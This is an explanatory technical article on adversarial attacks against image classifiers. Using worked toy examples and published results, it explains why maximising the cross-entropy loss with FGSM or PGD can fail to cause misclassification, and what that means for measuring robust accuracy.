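# Why raising a classifier's loss does not guarantee misclassification

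## What does an attack try to change, and what does it measure instead?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Someone who knows the network can often alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network puts it in the wrong class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the procedure for producing it an attack. Attacks are a security problem, but they are also the usual way to measure how robust a classifier is. Researchers attack the classifier and count how often it fails.

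An attack aims to make a classifier's prediction wrong. Nearly all attacks try to do this indirectly, by raising a number that tends to go up as predictions go wrong.

### From scores to a prediction

For each input, a classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A toy classifier from *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), by Robey, Latorre and colleagues, is small enough to work through by hand. Its input is just two numbers, x₁ and x₂ (a picture with two pixels, say), and it has three classes with these logits:

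z₁ = −x₂, z₂ = −x₁, z₃ = x₁

The input (0, −1) has true class 1. Its logits are (1, 0, 0), so the classifier correctly predicts class 1.

The classifier turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Here the powers are 2.718, 1 and 1, which sum to 4.718, so the probabilities are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the logits and the probabilities give the same prediction.

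There are several ways to grade this output. The classification error, also called the 0-1 loss, is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, so here it is 0. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class: −ln 0.576, or 0.551. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, which is 0 − 1 = −1. With class 1 as the true class, both losses have short formulas in the logits:

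cross-entropy loss = −z₁ + ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃)

margin loss = −z₁ + max(z₂, z₃)

The margin loss is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. Conventions differ only for exact ties, which *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) counts as errors. The cross-entropy loss has no such fixed threshold in general, because it depends only on the total probability assigned to the wrong classes, not on how that probability is split among them.

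The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. In the toy classifier, class 1 ties with class 3 where x₁ = −x₂ and with class 2 where x₁ = x₂. The inputs assigned to class 1 therefore fill a wedge that opens downwards from (0, 0). The input (0, −1) lies on the wedge's centre line, one unit below the tip.

### The attacker's problem

If an attacker could change an image without limit, they could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, and we would learn nothing about the classifier from its new prediction. So each evaluation defines an allowed set of inputs that the attacker may use in place of the original. This set usually contains every input with valid pixel values within some distance epsilon (ε) of the original.

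Two distances are common. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. A typical L-infinity limit for small colour photographs is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For the toy input with ε = 0.8, the L2 limit gives a disc of radius 0.8 around (0, −1), and the L-infinity limit gives a square extending 0.8 from the same point along each axis.

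The attacker wants to find any point in the allowed set with classification error 1. Robey and colleagues write this as maximising the classification error over the allowed set, which is equivalent because the error can only be 0 or 1. An input that the classifier gets narrowly wrong counts as much as one it gets wrong with total confidence. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack needs a particular one.

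In the toy case, one of the nearest points on the decision boundary is (0.5, −0.5), which is 0.707 away in L2 distance and 0.5 away in L-infinity distance. Both distances are below 0.8, so the disc and the square both contain misclassified points. For example, the square contains (0.8, −0.2), where the logits are (0.2, −0.8, 0.8) and the classifier predicts class 3.

### Why attackers climb a different function

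Nobody can draw the boundary of a real classifier like this. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers, which allow far too many combinations of changes to search by trial and error. The gradient, which lists a function's slope with respect to each input number, makes attacks practical. Backpropagation, an algorithm used to train neural networks, computes all these slopes in one pass, and an attacker can then nudge every number in the helpful direction at once.

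The gradient of the classification error gives an attack no useful direction. The error is 0 throughout the wedge around the toy input and jumps to 1 just across the boundary. Its slope is zero on either side and undefined at the jump, so the gradient at (0, −1) doesn't show that a boundary lies 0.707 away. Grosse's lecture notes, *Training a Classifier*, explain that training can't use classification error directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

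The standard fix is a surrogate loss, a smooth function to optimise in place of the error. Attackers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is already available from training. At the toy input its gradient is (0, 0.424), so increasing x₂ raises the loss.

Replacing classification error with cross-entropy loss is well justified in training because the loss, suitably scaled, is never below the error. Pushing the loss towards zero therefore forces the error down too. But an attacker pushes the loss up, and as Robey and colleagues point out, raising an upper bound on the error does not guarantee that the error rises.

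### One step: the fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM treats the loss as linear near the original input. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the change that raises a linear loss the most is to move every number in the input by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

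x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose a linear score has n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. Changing each input by ε in the right direction moves the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs, while the L-infinity distance stays at ε.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM's straight-line approximation of the loss finds exactly the change that raises the loss most within the limit ε. Because there is only one wrong class, a higher loss always means a smaller lead for the right class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a neural network for all ten digits, the same ε produced an error rate of 89.4%, so about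 one altered digit in ten still got the right label.

The toy classifier shows how that can happen. Its gradient at (0, −1) is zero in the first coordinate, because moving sideways raises the logit of one wrong class exactly as much as it lowers the other's. So under the L-infinity limit of 0.8, FGSM moves straight up to (0, −0.2), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0). The probability of the true class has dropped from 0.576 to 0.379 and the cross-entropy loss has risen from 0.551 to 0.970, but the prediction is still class 1, even though the square of allowed points contains many that are misclassified.

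Allowing a larger perturbation does not reliably help either. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. At the smallest ε they tried, 2 steps out of 255, the attack halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 network. Accuracy then stayed at roughly that level until ε reached 32. They state that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification: "sometimes the attacker wins, and sometimes the machine learning model wins".

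### Many steps: projected gradient descent

A loss surface is rarely straight over the whole allowed set, so it makes sense to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this by repeating FGSM with a step of one pixel level and clipping the result back into the allowed set each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the same kind of iteration from many random starting points and made it the standard test under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). (The name is a slight misnomer, since the attacker is climbing the loss.) In its plain form it goes like this:

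1. Pick a random point in the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss at the current point.
3. Move each number by a small step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If the new point lies outside the allowed set, replace it with the nearest point inside. Under an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each number to within ε of its original value.
5. Check whether the prediction is now wrong. If so, stop; if not, go back to step 2 until the budget of steps runs out, then perhaps restart from a new random point.

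The check in step 5 uses the classification error itself. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) makes this explicit in its pseudocode, where the attack uses the surrogate loss to choose where to move and the classification error to choose which point to keep.

Here is a run on the toy input with the L-infinity limit of 0.8, a step size of 0.2 and a random start at (0.2, −1.1). It continues past the first success to show the effect of the projection.

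| Step | Point | Logits | Cross-entropy loss | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0.2, −1.1) | (1.1, −0.2, 0.2) | 0.518 | −0.9 | 1, right |
| 1 | (0.4, −0.9) | (0.9, −0.4, 0.4) | 0.631 | −0.5 | 1, right |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.7) | (0.7, −0.6, 0.6) | 0.778 | −0.1 | 1, right |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.8, 0.8) | 0.964 | 0.3 | 3, wrong |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.3) | (0.3, −0.8, 0.8) | 1.092 | 0.5 | 3, wrong |
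| 5 | (0.8, −0.2) | (0.2, −0.8, 0.8) | 1.160 | 0.6 | 3, wrong |

At step 4, the gradient would move x₁ to 1.0, but the projection returns it to 0.8. The same happens at step 5, and x₂ reaches its limit of −0.2.

The run veered towards class 3 because it started slightly to the right of the centre line, which broke the balance between the wrong classes. Had it started exactly at (0, −1), it would have gone straight up the centre line and stopped where FGSM did, with the prediction still correct.

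### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack is easy to verify by running the classifier on the altered input and checking the prediction. A failed attack shows only that this search, with this loss, step size and number of restarts, found no misclassified input. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, therefore recommends that researchers report failed attacks along with the search procedure, and not as evidence of robustness against every allowed change.

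The same asymmetry affects the field's main metric, robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right at every point in their allowed sets. Evaluators cannot check every point, so they attack each test input and count those for which the attack finds no misclassified point. Some of these inputs are robust, but others have misclassified points that the attack missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

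In normal testing, the average loss on fresh data is roughly as likely to be too low as too high, and more data shrinks the error. The error in risk measured with an attack is worse. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that this measurement is biased downwards, and that more test data does not reduce the bias. Only a better attack does. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network under PGD, and Gowal and colleagues later lowered the figure to 44.03% with a different surrogate. Some drops were much larger. Uesato and colleagues retested one defence with a reported robust accuracy of 75% and found less than 10%, and another defence's reported 75% fell to zero. They attribute such drops to defences that made misclassified inputs hard to find without removing them.

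For small networks, an exact solver can show how many errors an attack misses. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) turns the search for a misclassified input into an optimisation problem, which the solver settles by finding such an input or proving that none exists within the allowed perturbation. For one digit classifier at ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% of test images, while the exact figure was 48.98%. An evaluator relying on PGD would have reported a robust accuracy of about 61% when the true figure was 51%. At ε = 0.1, the gap for a network with the same architecture was much smaller, 4.11% against 4.38%. These comparisons do not show whether PGD missed errors because it failed to raise the loss enough or because it raised the loss without causing misclassification.

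Exact verification quickly takes too much computation as networks grow, so most methods for larger networks use conservative approximations. These can fail to certify inputs that are in fact robust, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes. The share of inputs they certify is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the true value lies between it and the accuracy measured under attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, observe that a single counterexample refutes a certificate for a given input, whereas no single failure can refute a measured robust accuracy of, say, 60%, which already allows for failures.

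An attack can fail on an input because it did not raise the loss enough. But in the toy example, FGSM ended at a point with a cross-entropy loss of 0.970 where the prediction was still right, while PGD's first success, in the same square, had a lower loss of 0.964. When does raising the surrogate loss lead to a wrong prediction?

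## How can the loss rise while the prediction stays right?

The cross-entropy loss rises as the probability of the true class falls, but the prediction changes only when a wrong class becomes more probable than the true one. If an attack takes probability from the true class and spreads it over several wrong ones, the loss can rise substantially before the prediction changes.

### Where the loss settles the prediction

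Some values of the loss determine whether the prediction is correct. If a classifier with K classes assigns probability p to the true class, its loss is −ln p.

If the true class's probability p is above 1/2, the wrong classes have less than 1/2 between them, so none of them can be more probable than the true class and the prediction is right. Because p is above 1/2 whenever the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the loss can rise within that range without making the prediction wrong.

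With K classes, a cross-entropy loss above ln K guarantees misclassification. At that loss, the correct class has a probability p below 1/K, so the K − 1 wrong classes share a probability of more than (K − 1)/K. Their average is then above 1/K, so at least one of them is more probable than the correct class.

Between these two values the prediction can go either way. If we spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, each gets (1 − p)/(K − 1), which is less than p when p is above 1/K, so the prediction is right. If we put it all on one wrong class, that class gets 1 − p, which is more than 1/2, so the prediction is wrong. The loss is the same in both cases because p is the same. Le and colleagues derive the same two limits by finding how high the loss can get on correct outputs (anything up to ln K) and how low it can get on wrong ones (ln 2).

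| Number of classes | Certainly right if the loss is below | Certainly wrong if the loss is above | True-class probability in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | no gap |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 10% to 50% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 1% to 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 6.91 | 0.1% to 50% |

The lowest loss a correct prediction can have is the same for any number of classes, but the upper limit grows with the number of classes. A classifier with a thousand classes can give the true class a probability barely above 0.1% and still be right, as long as every other class gets less.

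Inside this ambiguous band, a higher loss can go with a better prediction. Take three classes, the first of which is the true one, and compare two outputs:

- (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) has a loss of 0.916, and the prediction is right.
- (0.45, 0.55, 0.00) has a loss of 0.799, and the prediction is wrong.

An attack that picks the output with the higher loss picks the first, which is still correct, so the attack fails. Trained networks can also have a lower loss on a wrong answer than on a right one. For each of eight pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, Le and colleagues found an unaltered photograph that one network got wrong and the other got right, even though the first network had the lower loss.

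It's also possible to say how loosely the two losses are tied together. Let m be the margin loss, and let S be the sum, over all wrong classes, of e raised to the power of that class's logit minus the true-class logit. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + S). The largest term of S is e^m, and S has K − 1 terms, so S lies between e^m and (K − 1)e^m. This gives

ln(1 + e^m) ≤ cross-entropy loss ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1)e^m)

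With K classes, the margin loss at a given cross-entropy loss can vary over a range of width ln(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

### With two classes, only distance is left

For two classes, the width is ln 1, which is zero. The only wrong class gains all the probability that the correct class loses, so the cross-entropy loss is exactly ln(1 + e^m). It rises whenever the margin loss rises and passes 0.693 when the prediction changes. The input with the highest cross-entropy loss in the allowed set therefore also has the highest margin loss. If the prediction is right at that input, it is right everywhere in the allowed set.

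The loss can still rise a great deal while the prediction stays the same, because the loss started so low. The lead is the true-class logit minus the highest wrong-class logit, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed. In the two-class case, cutting the lead from 10 to 1 raises the loss almost 7,000-fold, from 0.000045 to 0.313, without changing the prediction.

This matters in practice because ordinary networks are extremely confident. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on making classifiers harder to copy through their outputs, reports that the median total probability a CIFAR-10 network gave to all classes except the top one was 8 × 10⁻⁷. If the top class is the true one, the loss is approximately the same number. The loss on such an image could grow more than 800,000-fold and still be below 0.693, the level under which the prediction must be correct. If an attack multiplied the loss by a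 thousand, we can conclude very little from that unless we also know the loss before and after.

### Do robust classifiers fall in the ambiguous band?

With more than two classes, the ambiguity matters only if real outputs fall in the band. The inequality above implies that a correct prediction can have a loss above ln 2 only if (K − 1)e^m > 1, that is, only if its lead is below ln(K − 1).

Before any attack, most outputs of ordinary networks fail this test. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the top two logits has to be below 2.2, and *ADS-C* reports a 10th percentile of 3.9 and a median of 14.4. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, the limit is 4.6 and the median gap is 5.5. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes, the limit is 5.3 and the median gap is 8.3. An attack has to raise the loss on such an image through the whole low range before the ambiguity can arise.

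Adversarial training, the usual way to make a classifier resist attacks, trains it on inputs that an attack has altered. This also makes the classifier less confident. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The robust models were generally less confident on both clean and attacked images. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), which examined 23 robust models, also describes their "under-confident nature".

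More precisely, we need the gap between the top two logits rather than confidence. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) measured this gap in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the most common gap was near zero and few gaps were above five. The limit for ten classes is 2.2, so a sizeable share of this network's correct predictions could be in the band before any attack.

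When the correct class leads the runner-up by 1 logit, the loss depends on the other eight classes. It ranges from 0.31 (one serious rival) to 1.46 (nine equal rivals), and only the upper part of this range lies in the band. Another finding by Seguin and colleagues is weak evidence that several rivals are common. When ordinary networks made mistakes, they often chose the class with the second-highest average logit, while adversarially trained networks spread their mistakes over a slightly broader set of classes.

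In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks with different values of ε and sorted the attacked training pictures by loss. With a small ε, most pictures had small losses. With a large ε, the losses were spread out, with considerable shares of both small and large ones. This fits the idea that strong attacks push many pictures into or through the band, but finding how many pictures in the band the network still gets right would require each picture's prediction as well as its loss.

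### Pushing an upper bound upwards

The ln 2 limit puts numbers on the warning from Robey and colleagues that raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error. Every wrong prediction has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, so for any input

classification error ≤ cross-entropy loss / ln 2

Someone training a classifier can use this to bound its error rate. If the average loss over a set of pictures is 0.069, the classifier gets at most 0.069/0.693, or about 10%, of them wrong.

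An attacker wants the error, the left-hand side of the inequality, to be 1. Suppose the attacker finds the input with the highest loss in the allowed set, 0.970. By the inequality, the error is then at most 1.40. The error can never exceed 1 anyway, so this bound gives the attacker no information about it. Robey and colleagues conclude that an attack on the surrogate loss can fail "even at optimality", meaning even if the search works perfectly.

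A cross-entropy loss above ln K, where K is the number of classes, guarantees an error. The claim that the bound can be arbitrarily large while the error is zero is therefore slightly too strong, since it holds only if the number of classes can also grow without limit. But the ln K threshold is high. With a thousand classes, an attack has to push the true class's probability below 0.1% before the loss alone guarantees an error.

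If the highest loss in the allowed set is below 0.693, however, no input in the set can be misclassified. The upper bound can therefore prove that the classifier is robust on that set, but it cannot prove that an attack has succeeded.

Robey and colleagues show how much the loss and the error can differ by comparing two outputs for K classes, where the first class is the true one. Let δ be a small positive number.

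- Output A is (1/K + δ, 1/K − δ, 1/K, …, 1/K). The true class is narrowly ahead of a large, even field.
- Output B is (1/2 − δ, 1/2 + δ, 0, …, 0). A single wrong class is narrowly ahead of the true one.

The paper calls these numbers logits, but its calculation treats them as probabilities. As δ shrinks, the loss approaches ln K for A and ln 2 for B. With ten classes and δ = 0.01, the losses are 2.21 for A, which is right, and 0.71 for B, which is wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore prefers A.

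Robey and colleagues write that such an attacker will "always" choose A, but this is true only for small enough δ. A has the higher loss only if 1/K + δ is below 1/2 − δ, so δ must be below 1/4 − 1/(2K). For ten classes, this allows any δ up to 0.1, the largest value for which A is still a valid set of probabilities. For three classes the limit is 0.083. For two classes it is zero, so the example does not work, as it should not.

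A more important limitation is that the example lets the attacker choose freely between two outputs, while a real attacker can only choose inputs. The classifier determines whether inputs that produce A and B both exist within a small distance of the same picture.

### What the gradient points towards

To see how an attack could end up at something like output A, it helps to look at the direction in which it moves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input:

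gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) · (gradient of the true-class logit) + sum over wrong classes i of pᵢ · (gradient of zᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of wrong class i and zᵢ is its logit. The wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p, so we can split the first term among the wrong classes and regroup:

gradient of the loss = sum over wrong classes i of pᵢ · (gradient of zᵢ − gradient of the true-class logit)

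For each wrong class, there is a direction in which it gains on the true class fastest. The cross-entropy gradient is a sum of these directions, weighted by the wrong classes' current probabilities. If one wrong class has nearly all the wrong-class probability, the gradient points almost exactly in that class's direction. If several have similar probabilities, it points somewhere between their directions. The gradient is also small when the true class's probability is close to 1, which can stall an attack on a very confident network.

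The three-class toy classifier from the start has logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and class 1 is the true class. The direction towards class 2 is (−1, 1) and the direction towards class 3 is (1, 1). At the input (0, −1), these directions have equal weight in the loss gradient, so their horizontal components cancel and the gradient points straight up.

Moving up is a slow way to reach the decision boundary. One unit of L2 distance straight up cuts the true class's lead over each wrong class by 1. One unit in the direction of (1, 1) cuts its lead over class 3 by 1.41 and leaves its lead over class 2 unchanged. The attacker only needs to eliminate one lead to change the prediction, so moving toward one class is faster. But moving up raises the cross-entropy loss more, because the loss depends on both leads and the two cuts of 1 total more than the single cut of 1.41.

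An attack can still succeed with a mixed gradient. As the input changes, one wrong class may begin to score higher than the other wrong classes, which increases its weight in the gradient and turns the gradient more towards that class. Whether this happens depends on the classifier and the shape of the allowed set.

### A maximum on the wrong side for the attacker

Robey and colleagues use the toy classifier to show that the tilt may never happen. Their allowed set is the disc of L2 radius 0.8 around (0, −1), which reaches just past the decision boundary 0.707 away. These are the three points that matter:

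| Point | Class probabilities | Cross-entropy loss | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1), the original | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.551 | −1 | 1, right |
| (0, −0.2), highest cross-entropy | 0.379, 0.310, 0.310 | 0.970 | −0.2 | 1, right |
| (0.566, −0.434), highest margin loss | 0.399, 0.147, 0.455 | 0.920 | 0.131 | 3, wrong |

The third point has a mirror image at (−0.566, −0.434), where the classifier predicts class 2. Robey and colleagues reach it by targeting each wrong class separately, the idea behind their proposed attack.

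They locate the highest loss by inspecting a plot, and several equations on the way there do not hold as printed. The conclusion is correct all the same, and a short proof covers other radii too. At a point (x₁, x₂), the loss is

ln(1 + (e^x₁ + e^−x₁) · e^x₂)

For any fixed x₁ the loss increases with x₂, so the maximum must be on the upper rim of the disc. For a disc of radius r, the points on this rim are (t, −1 + √(r² − t²)), where t is the sideways distance from the centre line. Maximising the loss there is the same as maximising

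ln((e^t + e^−t)/2) + √(r² − t²)

The first term is what the attacker gains by moving sideways and the second is the height they have left. The gain is never more than t²/2, and the height is never more than r − t²/(2r). The total is therefore at most

r − (t²/2) · (1/r − 1)

If r is below 1, then 1/r − 1 is positive and every sideways step lowers the loss overall. The loss is therefore highest at t = 0, the top of the disc, which is the point (0, r − 1). The logits there are (1 − r, 0, 0), so the prediction is right.

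The point with the highest loss is thus classified correctly for every radius below 1, but the disc contains misclassified points for every radius above 0.707. Between those two radii, even perfect maximisation of the loss fails to find a misclassified point. For radii above 1, the loss at the top of the disc exceeds ln 3, so the point with the highest loss must be misclassified.

| Radius | Point with the highest loss | Loss there | Prediction there | Misclassified points in the disc? |
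|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0, −0.7) | 0.690 | right | no |
| 0.6 | (0, −0.4) | 0.850 | right | no |
| 0.8 | (0, −0.2) | 0.970 | right | yes |
| 0.95 | (0, −0.05) | 1.066 | right | yes |
| 1.1 | (±0.35, 0.04) | 1.168 | wrong | yes |

At radius 0.8, an attack can move from a wrong prediction to a right one while the loss rises throughout. Suppose it starts at (0.566, −0.434), where the prediction is wrong. The loss increases along the rim towards the top, so the attack moves left and upwards. It crosses the decision boundary at (0.235, −0.235), where the loss is 0.965, and stops at (0, −0.2), where the prediction is right.

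This is why it matters that PGD checks the prediction at every step. About one in 21 points in this disc is misclassified, so PGD with enough random starts would find one by chance.

The shape of the allowed set also matters. An L-infinity limit of 0.8 allows a square instead of a disc, and the loss is highest at the square's upper corners, (0.8, −0.2) and (−0.8, −0.2). The loss there is 1.160, above ln 3 (1.099), so the prediction has to be wrong. In a square, moving sideways doesn't limit how far up a point can go. For this classifier and input, the upper corners have the highest loss whatever the size of the square, and if any point in the square is misclassified, they are too.

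Croce and Hein compared attacks with different losses on dozens of real networks and found that the choice of loss made a clear difference under L-infinity limits but only a marginal one under L2 limits. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that cross-entropy is safe under L-infinity limits and unsafe under L2 limits. The toy example proves that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often it happens in networks with thousands of inputs.

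### Three reasons for the same failure

An attack that raises the loss without changing the prediction may have failed for one of three reasons, each requiring a different response.

Sometimes the loss can't rise far enough to cause a misclassification, because the allowed set contains no misclassified input. In the disc of radius 0.6, an attack can raise the loss from 0.551 to at most 0.850, and the prediction is right throughout the disc. For radii below 0.307, the highest loss is under ln 2, which is enough to prove that the point is robust. Between 0.307 and 0.707 the point is still robust, but the loss is not enough to prove it.

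The disc of radius 0.8 contains misclassified inputs, but the loss is highest at a correctly classified one. More steps, more restarts or a better step size would only bring the attack closer to that input. The attacker needs a different objective, such as the margin loss, whose maximum is positive whenever the allowed set contains a clearly misclassified input.

The search can also miss a maximum where the classifier is wrong. In the square, FGSM stopped at (0, −0.2) with a loss of 0.970, while the misclassified corners had a loss of 1.160. A better search would fix this without replacing the cross-entropy loss.

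Nobody knows the maximum loss over the allowed set for a real network, so we can't tell from a failed attack alone why it failed. If another method later finds a misclassified input in the same set, comparing the two losses helps. If the attack stopped at a lower loss than that input's, the search missed the maximum. This is always true when the attack stopped below 0.693, since every misclassified input has at least that loss. If the attack stopped at a higher loss, cross-entropy ranked a correctly classified point above a misclassified one, so the objective is at least partly responsible for the failure. This comparison could sort the errors that PGD missed and an exact solver found in the work of Tjeng and colleagues.

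Large comparisons of attacks give some idea of how much each problem matters. Croce and Hein developed Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On robust networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, it reached a higher cross-entropy loss than PGD with a range of fixed step sizes and almost always found more misclassified inputs, so raising the loss further does usually help. They then changed only the loss. Averaged over 43 networks, the measured robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with the margin loss, so the cross-entropy attacks failed to find misclassified inputs for an additional 4.5% of pictures.

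Part of that difference comes from the search failing rather than from maxima in the wrong place, because some of the 43 networks were so confident that the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanished. Adversarially trained networks are less prone to this. Le and colleagues attacked several, including three designs that can be compared across a ten-class and a hundred-class version. The two versions of each design have the same architecture, training methods from the same paper and the same ε of 8/255. The table gives each network's accuracy after Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and after an attack that maximises the margin.

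| Network | Classes | After cross-entropy attack | After margin attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet 70-16 | 10 | 73.51% | 70.84% | 2.67 |
| Same design | 100 | 48.18% | 42.86% | 5.32 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10, first method | 10 | 70.21% | 67.46% | 2.75 |
| Same design | 100 | 44.04% | 38.91% | 5.13 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10, second method | 10 | 70.54% | 67.84% | 2.70 |
| Same design | 100 | 43.84% | 39.43% | 4.41 |

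The cross-entropy attack falls behind the other attack by 1.6 to 2 times as much with a hundred classes as with ten. This would be expected if spreading probability over many wrong classes were part of the problem, because the range of losses at which the prediction can be either right or wrong extends to 4.61 with a hundred classes but only to 2.30 with ten. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the hundred-class networks are less accurate to begin with, so more of their pictures may lie close to a decision boundary, and the two attacks differ in how they search as well as in what they maximise.

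## What shape are the misclassified regions around an input, and how much space do they fill?

Whether an attack that raises the loss reaches a misclassified input depends on where the misclassified inputs lie. They could form small pockets scattered around the original image, or large regions with a boundary close to it. Early work suggested small pockets. Most later evidence supports large regions, although they fill only a tiny share of the space around an image.

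### From pockets to regions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely hits. As a possible explanation, they suggested that the pockets are dense, like the rational numbers, so that one lies close to nearly every test picture. Their noise experiments seemed to fit this account. One small digit network misclassified every training picture after tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, but Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors.

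Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, took the analogy with the rational numbers literally. They imagined a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number picked at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier would pass any test on random numbers, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to each one tested. They then asked what mechanism would make a neural network behave this way.

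A network's logits change continuously with the input, so if a wrong class has the strictly highest logit at one input, it also has the highest logit at every input close enough to it. Every such misclassified input is therefore surrounded by a ball of misclassified inputs. Likewise, an input where the correct class has the strictly highest logit is surrounded by a ball of correctly classified inputs. Continuity alone does not determine how large these balls are.

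Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the misclassified regions are broad. Starting from a picture of a 4, they plotted a digit network's logits along the straight line that FGSM follows. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the predictions were wrong over a wide range of ε. They argued that the direction of the change therefore matters much more than the exact point. They also noted that different networks often misclassify the same altered picture and often agree on the wrong class, which would be odd if errors occurred only at very precise points. However, the plot covers only one line, so it can't show how far a region extends in other directions.

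### Why random noise misses a large region

The failure of random noise looks like good evidence for small pockets. But in high dimensions, noise also misses enormous regions.

Suppose a picture made of d numbers lies at L2 distance r from a flat decision boundary, and everything beyond the boundary is misclassified. The misclassified region is then half of all space. A step of length ε in a random direction crosses the boundary if εu is greater than r, where u is the share of the step that points straight at the boundary.

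The squared components of a direction with length 1 add up to 1, and no component is special, so u² averages 1/d. A typical u is therefore only about 1/√d. When d is large, u is close to normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which gives

chance of crossing ≈ Φ(−(r/ε) · √d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072 and √d is 55.4. If the boundary is a tenth of the step away, the chance is Φ(−5.54), or about 1.5 in 100 million. Someone who knew the right direction could cross with barely a tenth of the step.

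| Distance to a flat boundary, as a share of the step | Digits (784 numbers) | CIFAR-10 (3,072) | ImageNet (150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 29% | 0.005% |
| 2% | 29% | 13% | 4 in 10¹⁵ |
| 5% | 8% | 0.3% | effectively zero |
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.0000015% | effectively zero |

Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so these figures also approximate the misclassified share of an L2 allowed set with radius ε.

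Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved an upper bound for the same situation. A random point in the ball is misclassified with probability at most

½ · (1 − r²/ε²)^(d/2)

In the CIFAR-10 example this comes to about 1 in 10 million. Two-dimensional examples can make the misclassified share look far too large. In the toy three-class disc of radius 0.8, about one point in 21 was misclassified. With the same ratio of boundary distance to radius in 3,072 dimensions, the bound puts the share below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

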